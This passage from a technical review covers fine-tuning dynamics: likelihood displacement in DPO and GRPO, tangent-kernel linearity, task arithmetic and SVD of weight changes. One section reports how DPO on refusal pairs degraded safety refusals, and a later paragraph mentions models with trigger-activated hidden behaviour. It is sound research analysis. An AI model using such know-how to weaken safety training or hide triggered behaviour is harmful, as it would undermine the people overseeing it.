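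The downward push appears to be broad. When training switched from supervised fine-tuning to DPO at a similar learning rate, the probability of even random word sequences began to fall much faster. These sequences resembled neither the preferred nor the rejected answer, so the faster fall is unlikely to be a local effect of pushing down the rejected answer.

Concentrated predictions may also explain why some models repeat themselves after DPO. Ren shows outputs that keep repeating phrases such as "thank you for using me". A model that gives too much probability to a few common phrases can easily get stuck repeating them.

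### Making rejected answers less unlikely, or pushing them less

If the problem comes from pushing down unlikely answers, making those answers more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. During DPO, other answers lost probability more slowly, and the most probable tokens dropped sharply at the start instead of rising.

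ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the resulting model's responses with those of a model trained only on preferred answers before DPO.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate according to ChatGPT | Win rate according to Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model starts slightly behind the other, as expected after training on worse answers, and then overtakes it. The judges disagree considerably about how much better it is. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of making rejected answers more likely from the effect of training on twice as many answers before DPO. Ren adds that the method is risky when rejected answers are harmful rather than just slightly worse, because DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from them. He suggests training on a variety of acceptable answers instead.

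Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, reduced the push itself. They trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and focused on "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives very low probability. DPO's factor 1 − a should weaken the push on these answers, but they argue that too much remains when a is between about 0.8 and 0.99. At a = 0.8, the push still has 40% of its initial weight. The factor also depends only on how much the margin has grown since training began, so at the first step a is 1/2 for every pair, however unlikely the rejected answer is.

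Their method multiplies the rejected answer's term in the margin by a "cooling weight":

w = σ((ℓ − ℓ₀) / τ)

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token and ℓ₀ is a threshold. The weight is close to zero when ℓ is far below ℓ₀ and close to one when ℓ is far above it, and τ sets how gradual the transition is.

On Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, which is larger than most models in this research, the method's captions for COCO images scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality. Standard DPO scored 136.9 and supervised fine-tuning 136.5. On MMMU, a test of questions about images, the method's accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 71.8% for supervised fine-tuning. These are averages over five runs.

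The cooling weight may not fully explain the improvement. It also removes the rejected answer's contribution to the margin, so a stays lower and the upward push on the preferred answer lasts longer. The method also has an earlier training stage, which Zhang and colleagues say keeps rejected answers reasonably probable, but their formula does the opposite by penalizing the model when those answers become too probable. They report that the cooling weight was the main source of the improvement in separate tests.

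### When the two answers are too similar

Razin and colleagues introduced the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the probability of preferred answers while the preference loss improves. Others had already observed this fall and attributed it to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-word answers.

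Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred words, each of ten runs applied DPO to one random prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability went mostly to variants such as lowercase "yes". This drop in the preferred answer's probability, called displacement, is benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

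The squeezing effect cannot explain these falls. The preferred word was already the most probable, so squeezing should have raised its probability further, and training also pushed it up directly.

Razin and colleagues explain the result through the final matrix W, which has one row for each token. A token's logit is the inner product of its row with the hidden embedding h, the vector that the model computes for the current context. In their simplified model, training can change h freely as well as W. DPO then moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. Through this movement, the logit of any token v changes in proportion to

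⟨W_v, W₊ − W₋⟩

Suppose each row of W is a single number, −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h by −1 − (−2) = +1. This lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but the logit of "Yes" increases relative to both. Training also updates W, which raises the logit of "No" and lowers that of "Never", so the logit of "No" falls overall only if the change in h has the larger effect.

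This makes the difference between the two analyses quite precise. For a single context, the tangent kernel of the simplified model is

K = ‖h‖² I + W Wᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The first term comes from training W and the second from training h. Ren and Sutherland's proof holds h fixed, which leaves out the second term and with it any effect of similarity between tokens.

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a score for how likely a pair is to cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all the positions of the two answers, then

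CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall. The formula simplifies their theorem, in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. They found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice and set them all to one.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two preference datasets, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the preferred answers' log-probability rose in the groups with low scores and fell in the others, with larger falls at higher scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted the fall.

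### Training to refuse that led to compliance

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generate two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. They used another model to label each response as a refusal or not, and treated refusals as preferred over other responses. When both responses had the same label, they used a reward model to pick the preferred one.

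Both models already refused most unsafe requests, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training targeted only refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, corrected for answer length. This raised the refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly well, but beyond that the refusal rates fell again.

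Pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses tended to have high scores, so a simpler rule that kept only pairs with one response of each type would remove many of the same examples. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction following, and they do not claim that displacement is usually catastrophic.

### Telling the two explanations apart

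Both explanations are first-order analyses in which the negative half of the gradient lowers the probability of the preferred answer. The squeezing effect depends on two of the three factors in the per-step formula, the gap and the softmax correction, while displacement through similarity depends on the third, the kernel. Both effects can occur at the same time.

The two explanations differ on which pairs cause harm. If the rejected answer is very unlikely and not similar to the preferred one, the squeezing account predicts harm, but a low CHES score does not. If the two answers are similar and both fairly likely, the predictions are reversed. A direct test would vary the probability of the rejected answers while keeping the CHES scores constant, then vary the scores while keeping the probability constant.

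The experiments above do not fully separate the two causes. Longer rejected answers tend to have both higher CHES scores and lower total probability. Training on both answers before DPO makes the rejected ones more likely, but it also changes the hidden embeddings.

The one-word experiments support the similarity account, and the refusal experiment gives it weaker support. The rejected responses in the refusal experiment were not especially unlikely at the start, because the models had generated them, but they became less likely during training. The rapid fall in the probability of random word sequences in Ren and Sutherland's experiment fits squeezing better, because a CHES score compares only the two answers in a pair and doesn't predict what happens to unrelated text.

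### Wrong attempts in reinforcement learning

GRPO also pushes answers down, but it samples them from a recent version of the model, so they are less likely to be answers the model would rarely produce. Each answer's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token gets its answer's weight, even tokens in a wrong answer that didn't contribute to the error.

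Ren gives the example of a model asked to count the odd primes below 30. In one wrong attempt, the model lists all the primes below 30 correctly but then omits 29 when it picks out the odd ones, and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO pushes down the correct list along with the mistake. Correct attempts contain the same list, so they can become less likely too.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, call the result lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when the training objective improves but

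log P_after(y⁺|x) < log P_before(y⁺|x) + ε

for some small ε ≥ 0. The definition includes correct answers that barely gain as well as those that lose probability.

In one experiment, researchers sampled eight attempts at each of 40 mathematics questions and took one large training step. Leaving out the wrong attempts gave the correct ones a much larger gain on most questions. But wrong attempts are also useful for training. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, leaving them out of full training lowered the average score on five mathematics tests from 41.1 to 39.8.

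Deng and colleagues therefore looked for the particular tokens that do the damage. For a token o in a correct attempt and a token n in a wrong one, they compute

α = (e_o − p_o)ᵀ(e_n − p_n) × h_oᵀh_n

The first product compares the two tokens' gaps between target and prediction, and the second compares their hidden embeddings. In the simplified model, multiplying the two gives α, the inner product of the tokens' gradients with respect to the final matrix. If α is positive, pushing down token n also pushes down token o. Averaging α over all tokens in the correct attempts gives a score for each token in the wrong attempts.

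This score reflects both earlier explanations, because an unlikely token has a larger gap and similar contexts have similar hidden embeddings. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) proves a related result for models that use search tools. In its analysis, correct actions gain less probability or lose it partly because incorrect responses are unlikely and partly because they resemble correct ones.

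The remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the negative weight on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. It raised the probability of correct attempts more than standard GRPO did, and more than removing the same number of random tokens from the wrong attempts. The comparison with random removal suggests that the gain depends on which tokens the score selects.

The gains in accuracy are less certain. The table compares the average over all five tests with the average over the three larger ones (MATH500, Minerva and Olympiad), calculated from the individual scores that Ren reports.

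| Model | Five tests, GRPO | Five tests, with NTHR | Three larger tests, GRPO | Three larger tests, with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins | 11.7 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins | 27.0 | 28.5 | 33.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (deepscaler) | 37.8 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

NTHR improved the five-test average in every case, but much of the improvement came from AIME24 and AMC. These tests are so short that one more correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME24 and 2.5 on AMC. On the three larger tests, the average rose slightly in three cases and fell in two. The largest model had the biggest gain in the five-test average, but also the biggest drop in the average of the three larger tests.

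## When fine-tuning is nearly linear in the weights

If a model's outputs changed in exact proportion to changes in its weights, adding up the effects of the training steps would give the same total change in outputs as analyzing the final weight difference. The two explanations would differ only in how they group the contributions to that total. Some fine-tuning runs are close to linear in this sense, and others clearly aren't.

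### One sum, grouped in two ways

Let τ be the weight difference θₙ − θ₀. The first-order expansion of the output around the original weights is

f(x, θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + J(x, θ₀) τ

If τ is the sum of parts τ₁, τ₂, … τₘ, the predicted change in output splits in the same way:

J(x, θ₀) τ = J(x, θ₀) τ₁ + J(x, θ₀) τ₂ + … + J(x, θ₀) τₘ

The parts can be any weight changes that add up to τ. If they are training steps, the decomposition gives a dynamical account, and if they are changes to individual matrices, or pieces of those changes, it gives a static one. Either way, each part contributes the same amount whether or not the others are present, so removing it from the model subtracts exactly its own term.

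Plain gradient descent links the two accounts even more closely. If J stays constant, each step on a training example xᵤ adds −η J(xᵤ, θ₀)ᵀ G to the weights, where G is the gap between prediction and target. The total weight difference τ is then a weighted sum of gradients that anyone with the original model and the training examples can compute. Someone with a list of candidate examples could look for coefficients that reproduce τ, although several sets may fit equally well. The order of the examples can change τ, because each gap depends on the earlier steps, but it affects the outputs only through τ.

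A model with only two weights shows how the expansion fails. Suppose its output is the product ab, and both weights start at 1. Raising each by 0.1 gives 1.21, close to the 1.2 that the expansion predicts. Raising each by 1 gives 4, but the expansion predicts 3. The missing 1 is the product of the two changes. It appears only when both weights change, so it can't be attributed to either weight alone. A transformer multiplies its input by many matrices in sequence, so large weight changes can produce many such interactions.

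Three conditions keep the expansion accurate:

- The weights move only a short distance. If M limits how fast J changes as the weights move, the error is at most ½M‖τ‖². A short distance is therefore short only in relation to M.
- The derivatives stay stable during training. Researchers usually check this through the tangent kernel, which combines the derivatives for two examples.
- The higher-order terms, including interactions between parts, are negligible on the texts of interest.

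A stable kernel doesn't guarantee that the linear expansion is accurate. For example, a model with weights (a, b) and output √(a² + b²) always has a gradient of length 1, so the kernel of its input with itself is always 1. If training on other examples moves the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the output is still 1, but the expansion around the starting point predicts 0. The expansion is wrong because the gradient turned by a right angle, even though the kernel stayed the same. A stable kernel therefore supports predictions of how training on one example affects another, but splitting the final weight difference into parts requires testing the expansion directly.

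### Fourteen tasks, with and without a prompt

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested for this regime on 14 text classification tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, on 16 or 64 examples per label. They used prompts to turn each task into filling in a blank. For example, they added "It was" and a blank after a film review, and the model chose between "great" and "terrible".

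They made three measurements, each with a threshold they had set by hand:

1. They built a predictor from the original model's tangent kernel and the training examples. It passed if it reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
2. They put the fine-tuned weights into the first-order expansion. The expansion passed if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
3. They compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning. It passed if the average distance between corresponding entries was below 2.

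The kernel predictor consistently matched fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and eight of these showed what Malladi and colleagues call kernel behaviour. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the predictor scored 89.2% with 64 examples per label, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, the predictor scored 77.8% and fine-tuning scored 93.2%.

Without a prompt, the predictor trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with one. Malladi and colleagues explain that a good prompt makes a task resemble pretraining, so the original model already does fairly well and its weights need to move only a little. They prove a version of this for infinitely wide networks, assuming that the pretrained network's error on the task vanishes as its width grows. The failures fit this explanation reasonably well. The TREC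 prompt added only a colon, and in two of the sentence-comparison tasks, the label "Maybe" made the text ungrammatical.

On AG News, a set of news articles, the kernel predictor did well, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the larger learning rate that gave the best accuracy. Near-linearity therefore depends on the training settings as well as on the model and task.

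They also adapted the kernel to Adam. Early in training and with a small learning rate, Adam moves each weight by roughly the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. For a single output, the kernel becomes

K(xₒ, xᵤ) = ⟨∇f(xₒ), sign(∇f(xᵤ))⟩

This kernel is not symmetric, so training on A can affect B more than training on B affects A. The approximation covers only early training, and Malladi and colleagues cite a concurrent result that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

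The analysis also covers low-rank adapters. At the start of training, the gradient for the adapter matrix initialized to zero is a random projection of the gradient for the full matrix, and random projections approximately preserve inner products. So if full fine-tuning is nearly linear and the rank is high enough, an adapter trained with plain gradient descent should have nearly the same kernel.

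The thresholds are lenient for interpreting a weight difference. An expansion can pass while recovering only half of the improvement, and two models can choose the same labels while their logits differ considerably. Malladi and colleagues describe the distance between kernels as relative, which suggests that entries could change by up to about twice their original size and still pass. Nearly every task met this condition, including several that failed the other two. The experiments also covered only one small model and short classification tasks, so they provide little evidence about long answers or long training runs.

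### A penalty for leaving the original weights

A developer can also push fine-tuning towards the near-linear regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which makes it more costly for the weights to move away from their original values. Let E be the initial error on the training data, L the largest rate at which the outputs change with the weights, and M the same limit for the derivatives. With squared-error loss, continuous gradient descent and a constant λ, they show that after training time t

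‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

The distance can therefore never exceed 2LE/λ. They then bound the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of a linearized model, which uses the first-order expansion in place of the network:

gap ≤ 2L²E (4ME/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

This second bound is much less reassuring, because it keeps growing with training time. Neither model's error increases during training in this setting, so their outputs on the training data can never differ by more than 2E. After enough training, the bound exceeds 2E and provides no information. A very large λ doesn't solve the problem either, because the proof compares a penalized model with an unpenalized linearized model. A strong penalty holds the penalized model near its starting point while the linearized model continues to learn.

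The experiments used rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base, with AdamW (a variant of Adam) and cross-entropy instead of the optimizer and loss assumed in the proof. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: output gap | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
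| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A stronger penalty always kept the weights closer to their original values, but it did not always reduce the output gap. On SST-2, the weights moved furthest without a penalty, yet the gap was smaller than with λ = 1. Distance in weight space is therefore an unreliable measure of linearity, even for one model and one task.

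Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict performance before training. They computed it on 32 training examples and took its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. With adapters on the same matrices, the condition number fell from 2,320 on CoLA to 451 on SST-2, 39 on Yelp reviews and 10 on IMDb reviews, while accuracy rose from 73% to 84%, 88% and 89%. The pattern is suggestive, but it may reflect how difficult the four datasets are. On IMDb, using different layers changed the condition number from 179 to 5,899 but changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

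Despite the paper's title, its linearity analysis covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty. The paper suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes impose a similar restriction implicitly, but leaves a bound for that case to future work.

### A kernel that changes in size but hardly in direction

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the kernel in much larger models. They trained adapters on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to classify the sentiment of financial text. During training, they compared the current kernel with the original by cosine similarity, treating each as one long list of numbers. The similarity stayed above 0.99, although the kernel's overall size changed.

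If every entry of the kernel doubles, each training step has twice the effect on the outputs, as if the learning rate had doubled. The relative influence of different training examples stays the same. Wang and colleagues use this to rewrite training as a process with a fixed kernel and a clock that runs faster or slower, plus an error term. If the cosine similarity is at least 1 − ε, the error in the rate of change is at most

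η‖K₀‖‖G‖ √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

where K₀ is the original kernel. For a similarity of 0.99, the last factor is about 0.14. The leftover term can therefore reach 14% of η‖K₀‖‖G‖, which is the largest value that the main term could have. These errors can also build up over a long run.

Another weakness of the cosine similarity is that it depends mostly on the kernel's largest entries, so the entries for weakly related examples could change a lot without lowering it much. These smaller entries matter for side effects, where training on one subject changes answers about another. A kernel that is stable in one kind of training can change in another, as it did between the safety training and the contrastive stage in Lu and colleagues' over-refusal experiment.

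The kernel can keep its direction even when the output isn't linear in the weights. If J doubles halfway through training, the kernel becomes four times as large but keeps its direction. A weight change in the second half then has twice the effect of the same change in the first, so the original J would underestimate the output change from later steps. The cosine test could also fail to detect a rotation of the gradients, as in the √(a² + b²) example.

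Wang and colleagues started with 1,000 examples from a specialist field such as law or medicine, then used the original kernel to select 9,000 general examples that had large kernel values with them. To save computation, they replaced the full kernel with the inner product of the gradients of the summed outputs. This adds cross terms between different outputs. Each cross term is small, but a model with 1,000 outputs has 999 of them for every term in the exact sum, so the approximation works only if they also cancel or leave the ranking of examples unchanged. Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for this.

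Training on the selected data improved average scores by 8.7 points for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 5.1 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 for training on the specialist data alone. Part of the improvement came from having more data, since randomly chosen general examples also helped. The selected examples helped more, which suggests that the original kernel contains useful information about influence. However, this doesn't test whether one can split the weight difference into independent parts.

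### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A task vector is a model's weights after a fine-tuning run minus its weights before. Task arithmetic adds, scales or subtracts these vectors to edit a model without further training. Adding the vectors for two tasks should produce a model that can do both, and subtracting a task's vector should make the model worse at that task.

This works well only if the vectors don't interfere. A model has weight disentanglement for two tasks if, for every input x from task 1,

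f(x, θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x, θ₀ + α₁τ₁)

and the same holds with the tasks exchanged. On inputs from neither task, the output should stay as it was in the original model. The numbers α₁ and α₂ set how much of each vector to add. The disentanglement error measures how often the predicted label on one task's inputs changes when the other task's vector is added.

Disentanglement and linearity are different properties. In a linear model, adding τ₂ changes the output on x by α₂J(x, θ₀)τ₂, whatever else has been added, but this change may still worsen the answers to the first task. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two tasks are disentangled in this linear approximation only if J(x, θ₀)τ₂ = 0 for the first task's inputs. A nonlinear model can also be disentangled if each vector changes the outputs only on its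 own task.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, asked whether near-linear fine-tuning explains why task arithmetic works. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP, a model that links images with text, on eight image classification tasks. They then put the resulting weight differences into the first-order expansion. Accuracy on individual tasks was much lower than with the full network, so these runs were not near-linear. They also trained the linearized model directly, which lets the weights adapt to the approximation.

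The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks after adding all eight task vectors.

| Model and task vectors | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing added | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearized model | 57.1% | 65.0% | 75.2% |
| Task vectors from training the linearized model | 76.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

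Putting ordinary task vectors into the linearized model reduced accuracy by about 10 to 14 points, so the nonlinear part of the network also helps with task arithmetic. Training the linearized model directly gave the best combined model at every size, although its lead was smallest for the largest network. Linearized training also improved forgetting. For the smallest network, subtracting a task vector lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on ImageNet, the control task.

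These results also show how much the conclusion depends on the threshold. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report how much of each model's single-task accuracy remained after the addition, which allows a rough estimate of the average single-task accuracy. By this estimate, the expansion recovered about 47%, 54% and 61% of the improvement from fine-tuning in the three networks. The two larger networks would pass the 50% threshold that Malladi and colleagues used for language models, yet Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues treat the shortfall from full fine-tuning as clear evidence against linearity. Both readings are defensible, because the expansion captures a good deal of what fine-tuning did but is too inaccurate to replace the fine-tuned model.

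As a control, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a linearized ViT-B/32 from random weights. Its average single-task accuracy was 27.8%, but adding the eight task vectors together gave only 3.8%, no better than guessing. The task vectors interfered even though the model was exactly linear in its weights. The researchers conclude that disentanglement develops during pretraining.

### Keeping tasks apart without strict linearity

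The main drawbacks of linearized models are that they take roughly twice as much compute to train and run as ordinary models, and that they may perform worse on individual tasks. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) uses a linearized model only during training, as a teacher for an ordinary model. The ordinary model is trained on the same task and to match the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer. Developers can then discard the teacher and run the ordinary model without the extra compute.

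Both models also have a penalty on changes that could affect other tasks:

(θ − θ₀)ᵀ C (θ − θ₀), where C is the average of J(x, θ₀)ᵀ J(x, θ₀) over a reference dataset

Multiplying this out gives the average squared change in output that the first-order expansion predicts on the reference data. A weight that hardly affects those outputs can therefore move a long way with little penalty. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, by contrast, use a penalty that treats all directions alike. The full matrix C is too large to compute, so Sommariva and colleagues approximate it layer by layer. As reference data, they use 15% of the ImageNet-21k images for vision and 100,000 texts from C4, a collection of web pages, for language.

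On CLIP ViT-B/32, their method reduced the disentanglement error considerably compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They also report that the student outperformed its linearized teacher, and conclude that task arithmetic needs only approximately linear changes with localized effects. This fits the earlier CLIP results, where nonlinear models could also combine tasks. Because the method uses both the teacher and the penalty, comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't by itself show how much of the benefit comes from imitating linear behaviour.

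Liu and colleagues look for the cause of disentanglement inside the network. They prove that two tasks are disentangled if the tasks rely on separate internal features and the first-order expansion holds. They accept that real tasks often share features, so instead of enforcing this separation, they add a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the columns of each ΔW closer to orthogonal. They report that this penalty improves several task arithmetic methods.

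The theory behind this method is less well supported than its practical results. It relies on the first-order expansion, which fitted ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP poorly in the 2023 experiments. Liu and colleagues show that the columns of CLIP's pretrained matrices are mostly close to orthogonal, and they present this as evidence of separate features. But the angle between two random vectors in 768 dimensions also typically differs from 90° by only about two degrees, so the columns could be nearly orthogonal without any specialization. Liu and colleagues do not claim that orthogonality in the pretrained model directly causes disentanglement.

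### Testing a particular run

Anyone with the original and fine-tuned weights can test the expansion without knowing the training data. The most direct way is to run both models on a set of texts, record the actual change in logits, and compare it with the predicted change, J(x, θ₀)τ. Software can compute this product without storing J, using about as much computation as another pass through the model. The R² score from the first section measures how much of the change the expansion reproduces. Logits are more informative than accuracy, which can stay the same while the underlying predictions differ.

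An even simpler test is to scale the weight difference τ and run the model with weights θ₀ + ατ for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In a near-linear run, half the weight difference should produce about half the change in logits. This test needs only forward passes, but it checks linearity only along the straight line between the two models. A run could pass even if parts of τ interact, because positive and negative interactions could cancel. Checking whether the parts act independently also requires adding each one separately and comparing the sum of their effects with the effect of adding them together.

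The choice of test texts can change how linear fine-tuning appears. One of Goel and colleagues' hidden-topic models might look almost linear on ordinary messages, where its outputs barely change, but behave very differently when a message opens with the code. A good average score would therefore not justify a linear explanation of the hidden behaviour. The tests should include texts on which that behaviour occurs, though these may be hard to find without the training data.

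With adapters, one must also choose whether to expand in the full matrix W or in the thin matrices A and B. The outputs may be almost linear in W but not in A and B, because the adapter multiplies A and B together. B starts at zero, so a linear expansion in A and B includes only the change in B multiplied by the original A. If A has also changed substantially, this expansion misses part of ΔW that an expansion in W would include, so results for one expansion don't necessarily apply to the other.

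How accurate the expansion must be depends on its use. Ranking training examples by influence may require only that the kernel stay constant up to an overall scale factor. Dividing the final change in output among parts of ΔW requires the expansion to be accurate for the whole of ΔW and for each part alone. If it isn't, the sum over training steps is still exact, but calculating each step's contribution requires the weights at that step.

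## Splitting weights and weight differences into parts

Every training step changes a weight matrix by a sum of simple pieces, one for each token in the batch. The weight difference ΔW contains only their total, so an analysis of ΔW alone has to split it without knowing the original pieces. Singular value decomposition does this with a fixed formula. Newer methods learn a set of parts by testing which ones the model needs for different texts.

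### What one step adds to a matrix

Take a matrix W that turns an input vector h into an output Wh. For each token i, let the error signal δᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the matrix is then

∇L = Σᵢ δᵢ hᵢᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th entry of δᵢ times the c-th entry of hᵢ. Such a matrix has rank one. After one step of plain gradient descent, the output for any other input h′ changes by

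ΔW h′ = −η Σᵢ δᵢ (hᵢᵀh′)

The training inputs determine which new inputs the step affects, and the error signals determine how the outputs for those new inputs change. If a new input h′ is orthogonal to every training input hᵢ, its output stays the same.

The tangent kernel also comes from these token gradients. The inner product of two tokens' gradients is (δᵢᵀδⱼ)(hᵢᵀhⱼ), the same form as the token score that Deng and colleagues used for GRPO. If δ is the derivative of a single logit instead of the loss, summing these products over all matrices and all pairs of tokens gives one entry of the kernel.

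*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) used the outer products to read gradients as words. The researchers took 100 factual prompts, chose a new answer for each, and computed one gradient per prompt in GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B. The rank of an MLP gradient can't exceed the number of tokens in the prompt, and it equalled that number more than 98.5% of the time. The exception was the last layer, whose gradient had rank one because only the final token's prediction entered the loss.

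They turned vectors into words with the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's final matrix as if it had come from the last layer. They applied it to the inputs of the first MLP matrix and to the error signals of the second. Because gradient descent subtracts the error signal, a step promotes the words with the lowest scores. When they trained GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", "Paris" had the lowest score in most layers, and related words such as "Macron" also appeared.

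Katz and colleagues call the result "imprint and shift". The step adds copies of the current inputs to the first matrix or subtracts them from it, which changes how strongly similar inputs activate each neuron. It also shifts the output of the second matrix towards the vector for the new answer.

They tested this by building an edit without computing any gradient. They took the last token's input to one MLP matrix and added a multiple of its outer product with the vector for the desired answer to the matrix. They report that, on 1,000 facts, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as leading editing methods. It did worse than one of those methods, ROME, at changing the answers to paraphrased prompts and at leaving other facts unchanged. The two vectors therefore account for much of a single edit, but not for everything that makes an edit general and precise.

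Fine-tuning is harder to analyze this way. Katz and colleagues studied one prompt and one step at a time, and found the vectors in early layers difficult to interpret. They also used plain gradient descent, whereas Adam rescales the update, so it is generally not a sum of one outer product per token.

### When singular directions match what training wrote

Training for one epoch on 10,000 answers of 100 tokens each adds a million outer products to every trained matrix. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has only 4,096 singular directions, so a singular value decomposition can't have a separate component for each contribution.

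The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the weight difference as

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The input directions vᵢ are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the output directions uᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are never negative and are ordered by convention from largest to smallest. Keeping the first k terms gives the rank-k approximation with the smallest sum of squared errors.

This sum looks like the gradient, but only in some cases can each vᵢ be treated as a training input and each uᵢ as an error signal. To see when, suppose that ΔW is the sum of two outer products, and ignore the factor −η.

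Suppose two training examples have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and error signals (2, 0) and (0, 1), respectively. Then ΔW has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 2 and 1, and its input directions are the two training inputs.

Suppose the second input is instead (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one but lies about 53 degrees from the first. ΔW then has rows (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with singular values of about 2.10 and 0.76. The first input direction is (0.99, 0.13), only 7 degrees from the first training input. The second input direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it is (−0.13, 0.99), about 44 degrees from the second training input. The output directions are now also about 19 degrees from the error signals.

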